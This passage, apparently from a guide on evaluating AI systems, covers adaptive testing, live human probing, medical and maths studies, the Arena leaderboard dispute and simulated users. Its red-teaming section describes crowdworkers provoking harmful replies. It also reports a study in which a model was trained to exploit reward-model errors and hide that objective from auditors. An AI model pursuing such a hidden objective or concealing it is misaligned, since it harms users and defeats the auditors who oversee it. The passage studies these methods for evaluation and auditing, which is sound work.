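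Ranking several systems also means making several comparisons, each of which can go wrong. The method requires 95% confidence for each pair of neighbours in the ranking. If five systems were really equal, there would be four such comparisons, and the chance of at least one false difference would be about

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

With ten equal systems, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be 37%. The program also checks its confidence after every item and can stop as soon as a pair passes the threshold, which makes a false difference more likely. Nearly all of the method's confident orderings were correct, partly because most real systems aren't equal, though the figure fell to 94% for summaries of government reports.

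A simple correction is to divide the permitted error among the comparisons. For five systems, each pair would need 98.75% confidence instead of 95%, which takes about 60% more items for the same gap in ability. Balkır and colleagues mention a less strict version but warn that it could cancel much of the saving from adaptive selection.

### Whether sharp limits require an adaptive test

The advantage of adaptive testing is clearest when a system's ability stops abruptly. If a system solves every problem up to a certain length and fails every longer one, an adaptive test can find that limit among 1,000 possible lengths with ten problems, by halving the range each time. A fixed test would need a problem at almost every length to be equally precise.

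*The Evaluation Blind Spot* makes a much broader claim, that adaptive evaluation is "the only path to substantially better evaluation". The paper represents a system's abilities as a solid shape in D dimensions, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Two different shapes can have the same width in every measured direction, so it calculates how much they could still differ after m measurements.

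With m benchmarks in D dimensions, the possible difference shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(D−1)) for smoothly curved shapes. For shapes with sharp features, which represent abilities that stop abruptly, it can shrink as slowly as m^(−1/(D−1)). In five dimensions, halving the difference takes four times as many benchmarks in the smooth case and 16 times as many in the sharp one. The paper argues that an adaptive evaluator could use half of its measurements to find the sharp regions and then reach the faster rate.

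The mathematics supports a much weaker claim. The paper only sketches the proof, and in that sketch the second half of the measurements go to the smooth regions. The sharp regions are therefore never measured more closely, and the remaining error there doesn't shrink as the evaluator adds measurements. If sharp regions make up 1% of all directions in five dimensions, the guarantee still allows an error of about a third of the radius of the space. For shapes with flat faces, the paper's comparison shows no gain from adapting. The theory also isn't direct evidence for ATLAS or Fluid Benchmarking, because it concerns which ability to measure next, while they choose items on a single scale of ability.

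The simpler argument about halving the range still holds when limits are sharp and the items are in the right order of difficulty. Real limits are usually more gradual, so adapting saves fewer items, as in the medical simulation where it reduced the test from 89 items to 58. Adapting also removes most of the common items that allow a precise comparison between two systems. Calibration is expensive too, and has to be repeated as systems become too capable for the items in the bank.

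A two-stage test avoids some of these drawbacks. Every system first takes the same short set of items, and the result determines which of several harder or easier sets it takes next. The evaluator can compare all systems on the first stage and run the items within each stage in parallel. If a generator can control difficulty reliably, for example through the number of steps in a problem, the evaluator may not need a calibrated item bank. A pilot should first confirm that the problems intended to be harder are harder, since one model did better on BeyondBench's longer letter puzzles than on its shorter ones.

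## Having people probe a system in real time

An adaptive rule can only choose among tasks that someone has already written or programmed, but the person probing System A in the arithmetic example could make up new ones. She followed up a surprising answer and ended up testing for a fault that nobody had listed.

Testing with people also reveals misunderstandings that arise in ordinary use. Test items usually state clearly everything needed to answer them, but someone with a pain in the side may describe it vaguely, ask only whether stress could be the cause, and then ignore good advice. An evaluator can anticipate some of this behavior, but it is easier to watch people do it.

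Researchers use live probing to see how ordinary people fare when using a system, to let experts examine an ability closely, and to search for harmful behaviour. Much of the procedure is the same for all three purposes.

### From a question to a reproducible finding

Who should probe a system depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. To test whether adults choose the right medical service more often with a chatbot, the evaluator needs a cross-section of the public and a comparison group without the chatbot. A comparison group would add little when testing whether anyone can get the chatbot to reveal private data, which calls for a few skilled and persistent people.

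Testers need to know the goal, but the evaluator shouldn't suggest what to type. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked mathematicians to prove statements with a language model's help, and gave them no sample questions that might steer them. In its ARIA 0.1 pilot, NIST (2025) wrote different briefs for two kinds of tester. Field testers used chatbots to learn about television series or to plan meals or trips. Red teamers tried to make the chatbots break their rules, for example by revealing how a series ends. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, so testers could look for leaks without handling anything harmful.

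The evaluator also sets how long people may spend, how many messages they may send, and whether they can use the system's tools or see anything besides its replies. Two teams' results are hard to compare if one had an afternoon and the other a month. If the developer updates the model during testing, the findings cover two systems, so the evaluator should keep the version fixed or at least record it.

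A pilot shows whether people understand the task. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran three small pilots, then rewrote their medical scenarios to address the participant as "you". In the main trial, some models timed out before replying, and the researchers had to replace 98 participants. If the researchers had logged only the final answers, those participants would have looked like people the chatbot couldn't help. A full log includes every message and reply, the settings and any technical failures.

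The evaluator should define what counts as a finding before probing begins. In NIST's pilot, a chatbot broke its rules if it gave out prohibited information or withheld permitted information. If only the first had counted, a chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would have broken no rules.

Someone other than the prober should then judge the transcripts, preferably without knowing which system produced them. In Collins and colleagues' study, some participants who doubted that they could solve a problem alone rated wrong mathematics as completely correct. Independent raters have trouble too. NIST's annotators couldn't tell whether a chatbot had broken its rules in 111 of 741 judgments (15%).

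The percentage of transcripts on which raters agree can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 transcripts, with only three in common. They agree on 86. Two people flagging 10% at random would, on average, agree on 82, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The evaluator would need to clarify the definition of a violation and have the raters start again.

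A finding also has to be reproducible, because a system's replies vary from run to run. If the evaluator replays the prober's messages from the beginning, an early reply may come out differently and the later messages may no longer make sense. The evaluator can instead restore the logged conversation through the prober's last message and generate the final reply again, say 20 times. If the bad reply appears in six of the 20, the report should give that figure. A second person can also try to produce the failure with different wording, to see whether it depends on one odd phrase.

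Finally, the report should include failed attempts. NIST asked each red teamer how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort these took. Results for individual probers are also useful. Suppose one person makes 400 attempts and succeeds in 20% of them, while 40 others make ten attempts each and succeed in 5%. The overall success rate is 12.5%, but the average prober's is 5.4%, because one person made 80 of the 100 successful attempts.

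### Exam questions answered with a chatbot's help

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU into conversations. The questions were fixed, but participants decided what to type. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and received $5 plus ten cents for each right answer. The researchers recruited 650 people for the full study. The main results come only from that study, while the published dataset of 7,336 conversations also includes some from two pilots.

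The researchers also asked each model every question 50 times, with the answer options included, and let it reply freely. The table shows the percentage of right answers. Its last column is for people who could use the chatbot straight away. Another group, who had to attempt each question alone first, got broadly similar results.

| Chatbot and subject | People alone | Chatbot alone | People with chatbot |
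|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, high-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28% | 73% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| Llama, high-school maths | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| Llama, college maths | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Llama, physics | 46% | 62% | 67% |
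| Llama, moral scenarios | 79% | 49% | 72% |

In maths and physics, GPT-4o helped people a great deal, but they still did worse than GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in maths, and far better on the moral questions, which people handled well and Llama handled poorly. On average, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone and by nine points when people used them. Someone deciding whether to pay for the larger model could reasonably decide differently depending on which figure they used.

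The format in which the researchers tested the models alone also affected how closely their scores matched those of people using chatbots. The scores differed by an average of 21 points when the models had to reply with a single letter, as on some leaderboards, and by 10 points when they could reply freely.

Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user entering the question almost word for word, the chatbot answering it, and the user submitting that answer. The researchers also examined more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up wrong on a question GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, so most of the users had not ignored a correct answer. Often they had asked a related but different question,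 or had left out information the problem needed.

Disabling copying and pasting probably made this more common. The researchers did so partly because people with a question of their own usually have no text to paste. That is reasonable for many uses, but a student with an online worksheet can paste the whole problem. For that student, the score the chatbot gets on its own may be the better guide.

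In the group that first attempted each question alone, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using a chatbot, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Because such studies are expensive, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, using conversations about 60% of the questions, and tested this simulated user on the rest. Before training, it made too few human mistakes, and its accuracy on each question correlated with real users' accuracy at about 0.4. Training raised the correlation to 0.63 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.65 for those with Llama. Giving each model the full question, without a simulated user, produced correlations of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama, so the simulator clearly improved the prediction only for GPT-4o.

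### The medical-advice trial

Bean and colleagues studied whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to GPT-4o (340 people), Llama 3 (343), Command R+ (314) or a control group (301). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and mostly chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and later checked how often a relevant condition came up in the conversations.

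| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right response when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%, whichever model they used. The control group chose the right response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between 34% and 48%.

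Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important details out of their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were relevant, so users did little better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

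Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign, though Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistency. A good doctor would have asked the first person how the headache began.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between the tidy case in a benchmark and what a patient actually says. Doctors close much of this gap by asking questions. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66. A benchmark that gives a chatbot the whole case at once doesn't test whether the chatbot can take a history.

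The trial's most striking comparison, 94.9% for the models alone against less than 34.5% for their users, probably overstates the loss in accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for every relevant condition may well have given a longer list, with more chances of a match. The gap was smaller for choosing a response, where only one answer was allowed, at 56.3% against less than 44.2%. For Llama 3, the gap on that task was not statistically significant.

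The participants were also acting out a scenario rather than feeling ill. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on medical exam questions wouldn't show this. The trial's models scored well on 236 such questions about related conditions, yet those scores were a poor guide to which scenarios their users would get right. Simulated patients were also a poor guide, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did.

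ChatBench's participants generally did better with a chatbot than without one, while Bean and colleagues' participants did no better or worse. The comparison groups probably explain part of the difference. In ChatBench, Chang and colleagues told people not to use outside help when they worked alone, whereas the control group in Bean and colleagues' medical study could search the web. An evaluator has to decide which alternative the system would replace in practice.

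### Mathematicians questioning language models

Collins and colleagues ran their study in 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared. Participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, worked on undergraduate-level proofs with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, in random order and without knowing which was which. They could have up to 20 exchanges on each problem, and afterwards rated every reply from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. The researchers received 25 entries with 261 exchanges.

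The two ratings had a correlation of 0.83, but they sometimes differed. Participants found some correct replies too wordy to be very helpful. One GPT-4 reply full of errors was still "somewhat useful" because it had the structure of a correct proof and named the right theorem.

Three experts then questioned GPT-4 more freely. Wenda Li asked about Chebyshev's inequality, under which a random quantity falls k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k², for any positive k. GPT-4 could have reproduced a memorised proof, so Li then asked whether the proof still held when k was 2, √2, √2 − 1, √2 − 2 or (√2 − 2)². GPT-4 answered correctly for each value, including that the proof fails for √2 − 2, which is negative.

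William Hart asked GPT-4 to prove that an infinite series of nested square roots equals 3. When it failed, he suggested removing one root at a time and looking for a pattern. GPT-4 tried this but made algebraic or numerical errors on every attempt. Hart concluded that school algebra often held it back more than the depth of the mathematics did. A fixed test would have recorded one wrong answer, with no indication of which part was too hard.

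These weaknesses were found in a model from 2023. Timothy Gowers, the third expert, described a much more capable system in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026). He gave it open problems from a paper by Mel Nathanson about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers consists of every sum of two of its members. Nathanson had shown that sets of k numbers between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1 can produce every possible size of sumset, and had asked whether a smaller range would do. In 17 minutes, ChatGPT found a construction whose range grows only in proportion to k², the best possible rate. For k = 20, 2ᵏ − 1 is more than a million, while k² is 400.

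Gowers then asked about sums of more than two numbers. A student, Isaac Rajagopal, had already found a range that grows exponentially with k. ChatGPT first reduced this to a range that grows exponentially with roughly the square root of k. When Gowers asked it to go further, it found one that grows only as a fixed power of k. Rajagopal checked both results and thought them correct. He called the first a routine modification of his own work, but said the second used an original and clever idea that he would have been proud to find in a week or two. An evaluator who had stopped at the first answer would have thought the system much less capable.

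Gowers says he contributed no mathematics. But Rajagopal writes that he asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether sets with certain properties could exist within a smaller range, and that ChatGPT's breakthrough was to construct such sets. Finding the right question is often a large part of solving a problem. An evaluator would need the exact wording and order of the messages to decide how much of the result to credit to ChatGPT.

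This is one expert's account of a few related problems, so it gives little idea of how often ChatGPT would succeed. *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025), a case study of work with GPT-5-Pro, accepts that evaluating a model as a research assistant is "inherently qualitative and non-scalable". Such evaluation depends on experts' time and judgement, and few other people were as qualified as Rajagopal to check the result.

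Experts can also study parts of research that a fixed problem leaves out. Hofer (2026), in *The Mathematician Leads*, found that a model's wide knowledge helped with a project spanning several fields but also made the model drift. Whenever it proposed a link between two areas, he required it to state exactly which objects it was comparing, what assumptions the link needed and where the link would probably fail. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) argues that progress now depends partly on abilities beyond raw problem-solving, and it reports mathematicians' experience with its system before giving the system's benchmark scores.

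### Open-ended searches for harmful behaviour

Finding harmful behaviour depends more on persistence than on a representative sample. In an early large study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who held nearly 39,000 conversations with language models of several sizes and tried to get harmful replies. The workers chose their own topics and approaches, and rated their own success at the end.

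Models trained on human feedback became harder to provoke into giving harmful replies as they got larger, while ordinary language models showed no such trend. Models that used a filter to pick the least harmful of several replies were the hardest to provoke, but they often stayed harmless by being evasive. Counting only harmful replies would have made them look like the best models. A small minority of workers made most of the attempts, and people who reviewed the same transcripts often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

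Live probing doesn't always find more problems than prepared prompts. NIST gave each chatbot in its pilot a risk score out of 10, with higher scores for worse behaviour. Annotators' ratings of the trip planner averaged 0.72 on five prepared prompts and 3.52 on the red teamers' conversations. The meal planner scored 6.30 on eight prepared prompts and 3.74 on the red teamers' conversations. Its prepared prompts were demanding, and one asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The comparison is rough, partly because annotators answered more questions about the live sessions, but it suggests that a few well-chosen prompts are worth running before live testing begins.

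### Planting an answer to test the probers

If a team searches a system for a week and reports no faults, there may have been none to find, or the team may have missed them. An evaluator can learn more about how well the team finds faults by giving it a system with a deliberately planted one.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high ratings from reward models, even when the ratings were mistaken and the answers were worse for the user. The model first read invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make. The researchers then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that it had only read about. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

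Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its internal parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send it messages and read the replies, and failed. This suggests that conversation alone is a weak way to find a well-hidden objective, but only one team was limited to conversation, and a different team might have succeeded.

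Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check each team's conclusion against what they had trained the model to do, instead of judging whether it sounded plausible. An evaluator can also use a planted fault to compare methods, amounts of time or levels of access, by giving them to different teams and counting how many find the fault.

A team tested only on a single model with a planted objective could pass by always reporting one. The test therefore also needs clean models, to measure how often the team raises false alarms. Suppose a team examines ten models with planted objectives and ten clean ones, in random order. It correctly identifies eight of the planted objectives and reports an objective in three of the clean models. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 30%.

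The chance that the team's next report is right depends on those rates and on how common hidden objectives are. If 50 of 100 models had a hidden objective, the team would produce about 40 correct reports and 15 false alarms, so 73% of its reports would be right. If only five of the 100 had one, the team would produce four correct reports and about 28 false alarms, so only 12% would be right. These figures assume that real objectives are as easy to find as the planted ones. An objective that arises by accident in training might be easier to find, because nobody tried to hide it, or harder, because it doesn't fit any description the team has in mind.

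## What findings from live probing do and do not show

Suppose a prober gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's address, and the chatbot reveals it again when the conversation is rerun. This shows that the chatbot can leak addresses, and no number of harmless conversations would disprove that. But it doesn't show how often leaks happen in ordinary use, because the prober was trying to cause one. If she had tried for a week and failed, the chatbot might still leak an address to someone who asked differently.

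### The rule of three

An evaluator who wants a rate has to count sessions, including the uneventful ones. Suppose 300 sessions produce no failure. If the chance of failure in each session is p, the chance of 300 clean sessions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

If 300 sessions produce no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of sessions gives approximately this limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure in the 300 sessions would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

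A failure rate below 1% may still be too high. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could fail in nearly 10,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million sessions without a failure. The calculation also assumes that raters notice every failure. If they catch only 70%, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 sessions with no observed failures is 3 / (300 × 0.7), or 1.4%.

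The rule requires independent sessions. Suppose 30 people hold ten sessions each, and each person repeats a single approach. In the extreme case, all ten of a person's sessions turn out the same way, leaving only 30 independent results and a limit of about 10%.

The sessions also have to be a random sample of the use the claim is about. If a chatbot leaks addresses in 5% of Spanish conversations and never in English ones, and a fifth of customer conversations are in Spanish, it leaks them in 1% of conversations overall. Testers who write only in English would never see a leak.

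In a directed search, testers choose the cases they think are most likely to fail, so the cases aren't a random sample. Even skilled testers may never try what ordinary users do by accident, such as leaving out the most important symptom. If the testers find no failures, the rule of three therefore can't give an upper limit on the failure rate. Planting a fault beforehand at least shows whether the team can find faults of that kind.

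### Errors that come from the probing

The same system can look better or worse depending on who uses it. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries play customers of an online shop in 18 tasks from τ-Bench, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. The dialect gap remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

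Differences in skill can even reverse a comparison. Suppose an expert makes System A fail in 20% of sessions and System B in 30%, while a novice makes them fail in 5% and 10%. B fails more often for both people, but if the expert tests only A and the novice only B, A appears twice as bad. The remedy is to have each person test both systems equally often, which gives average failure rates of 12.5% for A and 20% for B. Half the probers should start with A and half with B, because a trick learned on one system may work on the other.

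Leading questions can produce a failure or hide one. A prober who asks "You added the brother's stickers, didn't you?" may get a yes whether or not the system added them. A hint can also supply part of a right answer, as Rajagopal's question to ChatGPT may have done. Evaluators can reduce these risks by not telling probers the hypothesis or which system they are testing, and by rerunning important conversations without the hint.

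Judges also need blinding. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes an experiment, begun in March 2026, that turned some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Voters favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both effects statistically. An evaluator running a small study can offset the position effect by putting each system on the left half the time.

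Selective reporting makes even real failures look more frequent than they are, just as publishing only the best of 20 versions inflates a system's score. If a team invents 20 attacks that each work 30% of the time and tries each one ten times, the most successful will work in about six of its ten tries on average. Running that attack another fifty times and counting only the new runs would give an unbiased estimate of how often it works.

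One session can also produce several findings, which may not be independent. Once a chatbot has revealed an address, for example, that reply stays in the conversation and may make the next leak more likely. Eleven leaks in one session are therefore much weaker evidence that leaks are common than one leak in each of 11 sessions. The evaluator should count sessions with at least one failure and start a new session after each important finding. If each prober holds several sessions, the evaluator should treat probers, rather than sessions, as the independent units when calculating the margin of error.

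Results are also harder to interpret if the model changes during the study. On July 12, 2026, Arena restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onwards. It gave no reason, but an evaluator would have to separate results this way after any change to a model. To catch unannounced changes, the evaluator can repeat a few standard prompts every day and alternate between systems instead of finishing one before starting the next. The evaluator should also retest important findings on the version that users will receive.

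### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena avoids the shortage of probers by letting anyone take part. A visitor enters any prompt, reads two replies and votes for one before learning which models wrote them. Visitors had submitted more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A, leaving ties aside, is

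P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of votes between them. The program chooses the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 60 of 100. Each gap is then about 70 points, so A is rated 141 points above C and should win 69% of votes against it, even if nobody has compared the two. This prediction can fail if A's advantage over B is in essays and B's advantage over C is in code.

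Voters may also prefer a reply for its appearance. Arena therefore developed a version of the calculation that estimates the effects of length, headings, bold text and lists separately from the strength of the model. This version cannot adjust for features it leaves out, such as flattery.

The ratings at the top are very close. In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes between the two models. Arena also gives each model a range of possible ranks. The best rank in that range is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The two leaders' intervals overlap, so either could be first.

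A rating measures what Arena's visitors prefer on the prompts they submit. It isn't a failure rate, and a confident wrong answer can win a vote if the visitor doesn't notice the mistake.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. They drew on two million comparisons and examined 243 models. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

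Singh and colleagues mainly criticized selective reporting. Companies could test several versions of a model under anonymous names and publish a score only for the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They also tried the practice themselves. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

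Arena replied, correctly, that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Each score had an interval of about 20 points either side, and the scores of two equal models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The software developer Simon Willison similarly complained that Arena's first response skipped the question of cherry-picking.

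Singh and colleagues and Arena disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive.

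A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the 50 versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, their ratings would have a standard error of about six points, and the highest rating would be too high by an average of 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. A gain of 11 points raises the chance of winning a vote only from 50% to 51.6%. But in September 2026 only 13 points separated first place from eighth, so a gain of that size could still change the order at the top.

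If the versions really differ, choosing the best one can bring a larger and more lasting gain. Arena considers this a benefit, since it helps companies find their best models. But the gain may be specific to Arena. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts in Arena's style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a language model as judge, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. It does show that access to Arena's data could help a company do well on similar prompts.

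Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of that data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Arena said open models had received 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. The two figures are closer than they sound because the paper lists fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, which brings its total for open models to 38.6%. Arena agreed that it showed the best models more often, and said this improved the experience for visitors.

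It also denied having a secret policy or favouring anyone, saying that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues had found no private versions from academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew they could test privately.

### What Arena has changed

Arena still lets companies test several private model versions, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no fixed limit on the number. Arena also still removes these versions after giving the companies their results, so it has not adopted Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation, to publish every score permanently.

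Since September 2025, if a model took part anonymously before release, Arena has instead labelled its score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. Fresh votes correct well for luck, but if the old votes still count, they only dilute it. A lucky advantage of 11 points from 3,000 early votes would fall to about three points after another 9,000.

Arena has also changed how it handles unequal numbers of comparisons. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, was more consistent when they did not. Arena kept Bradley-Terry, but since July 2025 it has given less weight to comparisons that appear often. The change widens the intervals and does not address companies choosing which version to release.

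Arena also discards votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering. These votes made up less than 4% of the total. It limits repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and filters out people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

Constantin reports that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, from selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Arena therefore now earns money from companies whose models it ranks, though this isn't evidence that the rankings are biased. Arena publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check much of the calculation, but not the scores of model versions that companies withdrew.

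### Simulated users compared with people

Using language models instead of human probers makes sessions much cheaper. A simulated user adapts its messages to each reply, though the list of tasks can still be fixed, as it is in τ-bench. The evaluator has to check that the simulated user behaves like the people it replaces.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 airline and shopping tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

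The simulated customers were easier to help than real people. They tended to give all the details at once, while a person might begin by saying only that she wanted to return something. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's, while polite messages made up 15% of people's turns and 49% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the simulators' poor grasp of their instructions.

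People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score, which checks whether the shop's or airline's database ends in the right state. They considered 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people may be wrong, since a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong order, but a correct database doesn't mean the customer got good service either.

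The choice of simulated user also affects an agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that simulated the user. The agent's success rate on 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two agents were tested with different simulated users, a nine-point difference between their scores could be due to the simulated users alone.

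Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation makes the hardest tasks look harder than they are. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers used the same five runs to select the hardest tasks and to measure the simulated success rate. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task has a 33% chance of failing all five runs. Fresh simulated runs of the selected tasks would have given a fairer comparison.

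### The missing human inconsistency

Simulated people are also too consistent with one another. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) gave language models the beginnings of 300 real meetings and debates and had them write the next 30 turns. A judge model then looked for ten behaviours, including misunderstandings, interruptions, repetition and evasive answers.

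The real conversations averaged 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaboration. With ordinary instructions, the models' versions scored between 8.2 and 9.9, and the ten behaviours almost disappeared when a model wrote all 30 turns at once.

Asking for more human behaviour didn't solve the problem. Kamoi and colleagues listed the ten behaviours and told the models to use them as often as they appeared in the earlier conversation. Writing one turn at a time, GPT-4.1 then used them too often, and its scores fell to 1.3 for both qualities. Training it on real conversations raised the scores to 5.3 and 5.7, almost the same as for people. But the trained model reached those scores by repeating itself too much, with one speaker after another merely agreeing, which an evaluator who compared only the average scores would have missed.

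These were conversations between several people, so the results may not carry over to one person using a chatbot. The judge also agreed poorly with human raters on some behaviours, especially logical contradictions. However, Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to make its simulated customers behave more like their participants. Some features improved, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Training can help with a narrower aim, as it did when Chang and colleagues used a simulator to predict which questions people would get right.

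Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then testing the agents with people on a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and a range of difficulty. If the agents rank differently with people, the evaluator shouldn't rely on the ranking from the simulators. The conversations used for this check have to be separate from those used to improve the simulator.

### Petri, Bloom and automated auditors

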